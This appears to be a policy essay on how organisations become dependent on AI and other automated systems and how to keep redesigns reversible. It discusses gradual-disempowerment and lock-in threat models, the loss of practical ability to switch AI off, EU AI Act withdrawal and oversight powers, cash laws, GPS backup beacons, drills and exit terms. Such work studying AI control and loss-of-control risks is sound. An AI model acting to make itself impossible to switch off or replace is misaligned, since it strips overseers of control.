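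And the department never tried to do without AI. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. To plan a day like that every day by hand, the department would need a new team to start each morning, so 14 teams would be at work at any time:

14 × 50 = 700 people

These figures come from a seller, but the pace was real. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day. Replacing Claude preserved that pace. If the military had switched AI off, it would have had to find hundreds of trained planners or strike far fewer targets, though some critics of the war would consider fewer strikes an improvement.

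### How people could lose the ability to stop AI

Several recent works argue that whole societies will become unable in practice to shut down AI systems, even if doing so stays legal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a short version of the argument, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a longer one. The argument has four steps, and the later steps have less evidence behind them.

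Lock-in starts with efficiency, because a company that lets AI make routine decisions gets them faster and at lower cost, and competitors have to follow or lose business. There is good evidence for this in some industries. Amazon's automation team expected robots to cut the cost of each item, and shopping agents worked faster through MCP than by browsing. But the pattern doesn't always hold. Kroger automated its grocery warehouses and then closed three of them because they lost money.

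People then adapt the surroundings to the machine. This step is also well supported by examples such as Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, Denmark's digital-ready laws and web pages with tools for agents. Hendrycks and colleagues add that adaptation leads to more adaptation. Once AI sets the pace of an operation, people need more AI to keep up. A software team that produces three times as many changes may need agents to review them as well as to write them.

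In the third step, alternatives disappear. Canada cut its pay advisers before Phoenix worked, and Denmark's tax administration cut its debt collectors before EFI worked. But these are single organisations, and others kept an alternative or could borrow one from nearby. Nobody has measured how common either outcome is across an economy.

Finally, a government or a board still has the legal authority to stop the system but cannot bear the consequences of stopping it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a power grid, and write that the "cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". Denmark came close to this step on a small scale with EFI, which it could not simply turn off even after suspending automatic collection. It is still a forecast that a whole economy will reach this step.

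*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why the loss might spread beyond individual organisations. Ordinary people have some bargaining power with governments and companies, which need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, people lose this bargaining power, including the power to insist on changes to AI. No country is near that point. Kulveit and colleagues are extrapolating from today's incentives, and their conclusion depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all paid work.

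### Control over the machine and control over the outcome

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, whereas most writers on the subject mean control over an AI system. A farmer who controls his fields well and has a fine harvest can still lack control in this sense, because he will go hungry if he can't cook. This definition makes the fourth step easier to examine.

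By this definition, the hospital can have full control of its robots but little control of its deliveries. It can stop every robot with one switch, but if it has no porters, the switch doesn't help it get blood to the operating theatre in ten minutes. The robots have not gained any power, and Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

They name four things that control requires, and a redesign can damage any of them. People must be able to set and revise their goals. People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with problems, which NATS lacked when its flight-plan software failed. The parts of an organisation must also work towards roughly the same goals. An update or a replacement model may repair bad decisions inside the loop, but it won't bring back staff who have gone, such as the porters.

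An organization can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. The hospital may be unable to run its own deliveries for a month but still be able to hire a courier firm or change its plans for the following year.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar distinction to the worst case, permanent disempowerment. Delegating decisions to AI does not in itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment would also require the loss of every realistic way back. The paper treats each step from delegation to that point as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. By that standard, the known cases of lock-in support only the early steps. Canada's Phoenix payroll system, for example, has caused misery for more than ten years,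 but the government can still replace it.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out society, which will argue, organise, strike, vote and perhaps riot when it notices it is losing control. He reads *Gradual Disempowerment* as describing many loops in which one loss makes the next more likely, but none in which a loss provokes people to reverse it. He calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts.

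Workers' past resistance to new technology supports Jedlička's argument. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. Countries also differ, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds under different rules rather than cause the same permanent loss of control everywhere.

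Reversals such as the return to paper ballots and California's freeway ban on driverless Waymo cars support him, so a scenario in which nobody ever reverses course is a poor forecast.

But resistance must come in time and be able to win. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also lists lock-in among the forces that will shape AI's future, and he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend AI because their jobs and investments depend on it. Such a bloc would make a late correction harder, much as car owners in the 1920s made it harder to give the street back to pedestrians. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain a revolt. Jedlička is persuasive that the path will not be smooth, but a future of sharp conflict over AI is not reassuring either.

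### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes far longer because organisations have to change their procedures, staff have to learn to use the products, and regulators demand evidence before they allow a machine to do anything dangerous.

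Electric motors are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Factory owners gained little at first from simply replacing the steam engine with a motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their buildings and work around electricity. If AI follows the same course, the need to redesign environments will itself slow adoption. Each hospital, court and railway would then have to rebuild its surroundings before it could depend heavily on AI, and later adopters could see the mistakes of earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions, without having to solve alignment first.

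Lock-in depends on how much work would stop if an AI system became unavailable, and user counts don't measure that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported at the start of 2026 that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes adds to that number without depending on AI for anything.

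Adopting an AI system is fast and fairly easy to reverse when an institution doesn't redesign its work around the system. At the Pentagon, Claude went from its first clearance for classified work to a major role in a war in about a year and a half, although installing Microsoft Office there can take months. The department adopted Claude quickly because it added the model to software it already had, and for the same reason it could remove the model within the year.

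Slow adoption has the opposite drawback. Factories took decades to electrify, and by the end no owner could have gone back to steam without rebuilding the factory, though this did no harm because electricity was better. Slow adoption helps only if people use the time to find faults and keep alternatives, and a cost-cutting manager has little reason to do either. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for dangerous work under strict regulation, such as flying aircraft, and weaker for office work, where a manager can hand tasks to an agent without asking anyone.

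### Taking a model off the European market

The European Commission now has the kind of legal authority described in the fourth step. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

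The Commission also has milder options. It can ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole Union, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk, which might mean an update or narrower permissions. It can talk to the provider first and turn any commitments the provider offers into binding ones. Most disputes will probably end at this stage, since both sides would rather avoid a withdrawal.

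A withdrawal would be much harder than the Pentagon's replacement of Claude. Hegseth gave orders about his own department's systems, and contractors still struggled to find Claude in their software. The Commission would be acting on a provider whose model may reach a Spanish hospital or a Polish bank through two or three other companies' products. Somebody would have to trace those connections, and each user would need time to test a substitute. If the provider has published the model's weights, so that anyone can run a copy, a recall could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

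Everyone would also be looking for a substitute at once. If the withdrawn model handles a share *s* of all the work that AI does in Europe, the remaining suppliers have to increase their own work by

*s* / (1 − *s*)

If a model that handles 5% of the work were withdrawn, the other suppliers would need about 5% more capacity, which they could probably find in days. If it handled 40%, they would need 67% more, and computing centres take far longer than days to build. Shared protocols would help each user connect to a new supplier, but they wouldn't increase the computing capacity available.

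The Commission could spread the burden by ending new sales first and giving hospitals and other essential services longer to stop using the model. But each extension would keep in use a model that the Commission considered dangerous. A provider that believes Europe could not cope without its model also has less reason to offer the Commission a serious commitment.

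## What keeps a redesign reversible?

A regulator's threat to withdraw an AI system is more credible if people can manage without it, which depends mostly on what they kept when the system arrived. Some safeguards cost almost nothing, such as the American rule that machine-readable codes must not make a road sign less clear to people. Others cost money every year and may never be needed. Safeguards also differ in what they preserve. A paper ballot, for example, keeps a record people can check but doesn't keep anyone in practice at counting by hand.

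### The right to deal with a person

Brussels has an unusually strict law on keeping public services open to people who don't use a computer. Since 2024, the region's public bodies have been allowed to move services online only if they also keep a physical counter, a telephone service and contact by post. Several non-profit groups and two trade unions objected to two exceptions, which let a public body replace these three channels with something at least equivalent and skip accessibility measures that were a disproportionate burden. They feared that the exceptions would leave the law with little effect.

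Belgium's constitutional court upheld the law in September 2025 but read the exceptions narrowly (*La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise*, 2025). Any substitute must itself be non-digital, such as a travelling office, and a public body must provide the three channels or an equivalent even if doing so is burdensome.

In its summary on be.brussels, the region promises only "at least one alternative" to digital technology. That promise is much weaker for a deaf resident if the alternative is a telephone line. Enforcement is also uncertain. After the ruling, the literacy organisation Lire et Écrire and its allies were still calling on the city's municipalities to obey the law.

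Belgium's federal government approved a draft law in October 2025. It would require federal services to offer at least one non-digital channel and would set up compliance checks, according to the prime minister's office (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre). *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister*, in The Brussels Times, adds that the channel would be free.

Denmark makes digital self-service compulsory in many areas and exempts people who cannot manage it. Prajapati (2026), in *The EU is digital by default, but human by right*, recommends this model to the rest of Europe, where 40% of people lack basic digital skills. He argues that a right to human service also matters for everyone else when the system fails.

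The second benefit, a backup when the website fails, is much harder to provide, because a counter staffed for 5% of applicants can't serve the rest. The right to apply offline does keep some experienced staff and a working paper procedure in place, which an office could build on during a long failure.

### Laws that protect cash

Shops can take cash without a working network. Since January 2026, Australian supermarkets and fuel retailers have had to accept it for in-person purchases of up to A$500 between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. The Australian Treasury's *Mandating cash acceptance* (2025) compares this rule with no rule and with a broader one covering other necessities. The Treasury preferred the narrow rule because those consulted did not agree on what else was essential. It also favoured acting while many shops still had cash-handling equipment, because refitting them later would cost more.

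The rule exempts some businesses with a turnover below A$10 million, according to the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator. Small supermarkets that trade under the name of a larger business don't qualify, according to its guidance. The ACCC has also exempted two fuel retailers, one for ten years and the other for five. Penalties began in July. The ACCC can act against a shop that breaks the rule, but it doesn't settle individual disputes, so a customer who has only banknotes may still be unable to buy petrol.

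Sweden's parliament passed a similar law, in force since July 2026, for food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts (Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*). An official inquiry had proposed also covering public charges such as passport and health-care fees, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025). Parliament instead asked the government to investigate whether some public services should accept cash. The EU is still negotiating rules for the euro area. A European Parliament committee backed compulsory acceptance of cash, with exceptions, and the European Central Bank wants a deal by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules*).

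A duty to accept cash achieves little if customers can't get any. Between May and September 2025, up to 30% of the machines run by Bankomat, Sweden's bank-owned cash-machine company, were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few working. The banks still met their legal target of 99.7% of people living within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) explains that this was possible because the count includes ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41% of withdrawal points. Only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if staff think there is enough in the till.

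The target measures distance but not capacity, so banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities without breaching it. A law meant to preserve a fallback should also specify how many people the fallback must be able to serve, and inspectors should test it under difficult conditions.

### America's reserve of radio beacons

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air-traffic control, calculated what its backup for GPS would need to do before deciding how large to make it. Pilots used to navigate mainly by VORs, ground beacons whose signals give an aircraft's direction from the beacon. Most now rely on GPS, but an attacker can jam or fake its signals, so the FAA wanted to keep enough VORs for pilots to fall back on.

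Keeping all the beacons looked too expensive. More than 95% had passed the end of their economic life, and replacing them would have cost $1 billion, according to the magazine Flying. Early proposals would have closed about 500. The pilots' association AOPA argued for keeping more of them and for a slower timetable, though it accepted that closing some would free money for better navigation methods.

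The FAA's final policy, *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), sets two main conditions for coping with a loss of GPS in the 48 contiguous states. A pilot should be within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of a suitable airport with a landing procedure that needs neither GPS nor radar, and should be able to receive a beacon anywhere 5,000 feet or more above the ground.

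Planners chose the airports first. Where two were close together, they generally took the one that required fewer beacons. They then kept the beacons needed for landing at those airports and added others to fill gaps in the signal. They also kept most beacons in the western mountains and the ones needed for military flights and arrivals from overseas. They aimed to meet all these conditions with as few beacons as possible.

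A longer approved range helped. At 5,000 feet, the FAA had counted on each beacon's signal out to 40 nautical miles, and it planned to extend this to 70. The area covered grows with the square of the range, so each beacon would cover

(70 / 40)² ≈ 3.1

times as much ground. The network could not shrink by that factor, because mountains block signals and the circles have to overlap. By July 2025 the FAA planned to keep 594 of 896 beacons and had designated 194 airports, according to the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025). Aircraft needed no new equipment. Airliners mostly have a different backup, which works out position from the distance to several ground stations.

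This reserve has been harder to maintain than to design. Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, announced that the programme would close in July 2026 for lack of funds, after shutting 215 beacons. The FAA will keep more beacons than it had planned, but this doesn't strengthen the reserve, because most of the equipment is over 30 years old, there is no contract for buying replacements, and the options for keeping it running include stripping some beacons for parts.

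The FAA did at least test the signals with flight checks, which found that some beacons covered less than expected. Gaps remain, and the FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) proposes shading them on pilots' charts, because coverage has become too complicated for pilots to work out for themselves. But flight checks can't show how well pilots and controllers would cope if hundreds of aircraft lost GPS on a busy afternoon.

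### Do drills work?

The FAA urges pilots to keep practising with the beacons and warns them not to load the beacon approach into their GPS while they do. The practice is meant to prepare them for a GPS failure, so using GPS would defeat its purpose.

Airlines face similar requirements. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed, during instrument departures and arrivals, and with unreliable speed readings. The FAA also encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on routine flights when conditions are suitable.

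Experiments support practice but suggest that pilots need to rehearse more than handling the controls. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less regular practice were less accurate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Neither study shows how many accidents the training rules prevent, which would be hard to measure because accidents are rare.

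Hospitals practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail. In a survey by Sittig and colleagues (2014), 70% of the American institutions that responded had suffered an unplanned outage of more than eight hours in the previous three years. At the University of Vermont Medical Center, a cyberattack in October 2020 put the electronic records out of use for almost a month, and some younger doctors had never written orders on paper.

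*Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) examined 76 safety reports linked to outages of these systems. In nearly half, staff had not followed the backup procedures or the hospital had none. Laboratory tests were the most common source of trouble, so they would be a sensible place to start a drill. The reports cover only outages in which something went wrong, so they can't show how much safer a well-drilled hospital is. Much of the research on drills measures whether staff feel more confident afterwards, which is weaker evidence than fewer mistakes in patient care.

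A drill is still useful without that evidence, because it can reveal a missing form or a printer that works only through the network. It takes staff time and causes some disruption. Practising on real work, unlike practising on a simulator, can also harm the people being served. If AI helps an inexperienced doctor find more growths, patients seen on days when the doctor practises without it lose that benefit. Studies of skill loss have produced different findings on how much practice doctors need.

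### Exit terms

Contracts can make it easier to leave a supplier if the customer negotiates the terms before becoming dependent. Britain's standard contract for large government services requires the supplier to prepare an exit plan and help with the handover. But such terms are of little use if the customer has no working replacement. Britain's Post Office hired IBM in 2015 to replace Horizon, the Fujitsu accounting system behind the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of its branch managers. The Post Office abandoned the attempt the following year and went on extending Fujitsu's contract.

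The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a legal right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching, although a fixed-term contract can still include a penalty for ending early. The customer gets its data back in a usable format but still has to rebuild whatever it designed around the old provider's particular features.

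Banks and insurers have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. For technology that supports a critical function, they must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and identify alternatives. The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. This is the most relevant model for AI agents because it requires organisations to rehearse leaving a supplier. But a rehearsal on paper may miss the kind of dependence that surprised the Pentagon's contractors when they had to search their software for Claude.

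A supplier may charge more for accepting these terms, and testing takes staff away from other work. In return, the customer can switch suppliers, though it may still be unable to operate without the technology.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene while they are in use. These systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit, public benefits and medical devices. Developers build some safeguards into the product and can leave others for the organisation using it to put in place.

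As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

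Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards were running late, and the delay gives developers time to prepare. It also gives organisations more than a year to dismiss experienced staff and rebuild their offices before the duties apply.

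### A stop button without staff

Even when Article 14 applies, it will not require an organisation to keep enough people to do the system's work, so the imaginary hospital could comply even if it had no porters left.

Whether a stop button is useful in that situation depends on what happens when the work stops. If a system is demanding money people don't owe, stopping it helps them immediately, and they lose nothing while the office looks for staff. If the system pays benefits, stopping it may leave thousands of people without money for rent. A supervisor who can override single decisions is useful in both offices, as long as only a few decisions need correcting.

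Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish being able to prevent or interrupt a failure from being able to recover after one, and point out that preparation for recovery has to begin before the failure. Article 14 mostly covers interruption, while the beacon network is mostly for recovery, since it doesn't stop GPS from failing. An organisation needs both wherever a pause would hurt people, and a regulator could check for both by asking how long the service can run with the AI switched off.

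### How much should an organisation keep?

Reserve capacity costs money and can reduce safety. Money spent on a second workforce or an old network can't go towards improving the new system. NATS had good reason not to hire 200 extra staff as backup for its flight-plan software. If driverless trucks are safer than human drivers, a law that kept a driver in every cab to keep drivers in practice could lead to more deaths.

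This objection is strongest against safeguards that keep people involved in every operation. A reserve can run alongside the new system without slowing it down. American pilots can use GPS whether or not the radio beacons are switched on, and a shop that accepts banknotes can still accept cards. Such a reserve mainly costs money, and an organisation can spend less by keeping only enough capacity for essential work.

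The imaginary hospital's robots make 200 trips a day, 20 of them urgent. Suppose a porter can make 20 trips a day and costs £35,000 a year. Full fallback requires ten porters and costs £350,000. One porter could in principle cover the urgent trips, but they may come at the same time and porters fall ill, so the hospital keeps three, for £105,000. These three can make 60 trips. The other seven would cost £245,000 and add 140 trips on each day that the robots are out of action. If that happens five days a year, each extra trip costs

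£245,000 / (5 × 140) = £350

If it happens 100 days a year, the figure falls to £17.50. Full capacity therefore makes sense while a machine is new and unreliable, as Phoenix was when Canada cut its pay advisers. Once the machine has worked well for a year or two, the smaller reserve is usually better. Porters can also do other useful jobs on ordinary days, which lowers the cost of either option.

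Keeping only the essentials means somebody has to decide what is essential. Australia protects cash payments for fuel but not at pharmacies, and Sweden does the reverse. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, wanted staffed petrol stations included, partly because the large chains already accept cash and would pay little to comply. People who depend on a service that was left out may not find out that it was until there is a failure.

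A small reserve is also enough only for a short failure. The Riksbank (2026) advises Swedish households to keep 1,000 kronor (about $100) in cash per adult, enough for roughly a week of essential purchases. Three porters could similarly keep a hospital's urgent deliveries going for a week, but they couldn't replace the robots permanently. To switch back permanently, the hospital would need a way to expand the reserve, such as an agreement with a staffing agency and porters experienced enough to train newcomers. This would still cost much less than keeping all ten porters.

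### Questions to answer before removing the old system

1. Which work must continue on the first day without the machine, and did the people who depend on it help to draw up the list?
2. How many people, tools and records would that work take, and can staff get the records if the machine is off?
3. How long could they keep going, and how would the organisation add capacity if the failure lasted months?
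4. When did staff last do the work without the machine, and what went wrong?
5. Who can order a return to the old method, and is there money set aside to pay for it?
6. Which parts of the old system would be slow or impossible to replace once they are gone, and what would it cost to keep only those?
7. What record of reliable service would justify a smaller reserve, and who will check that the machine has achieved it?
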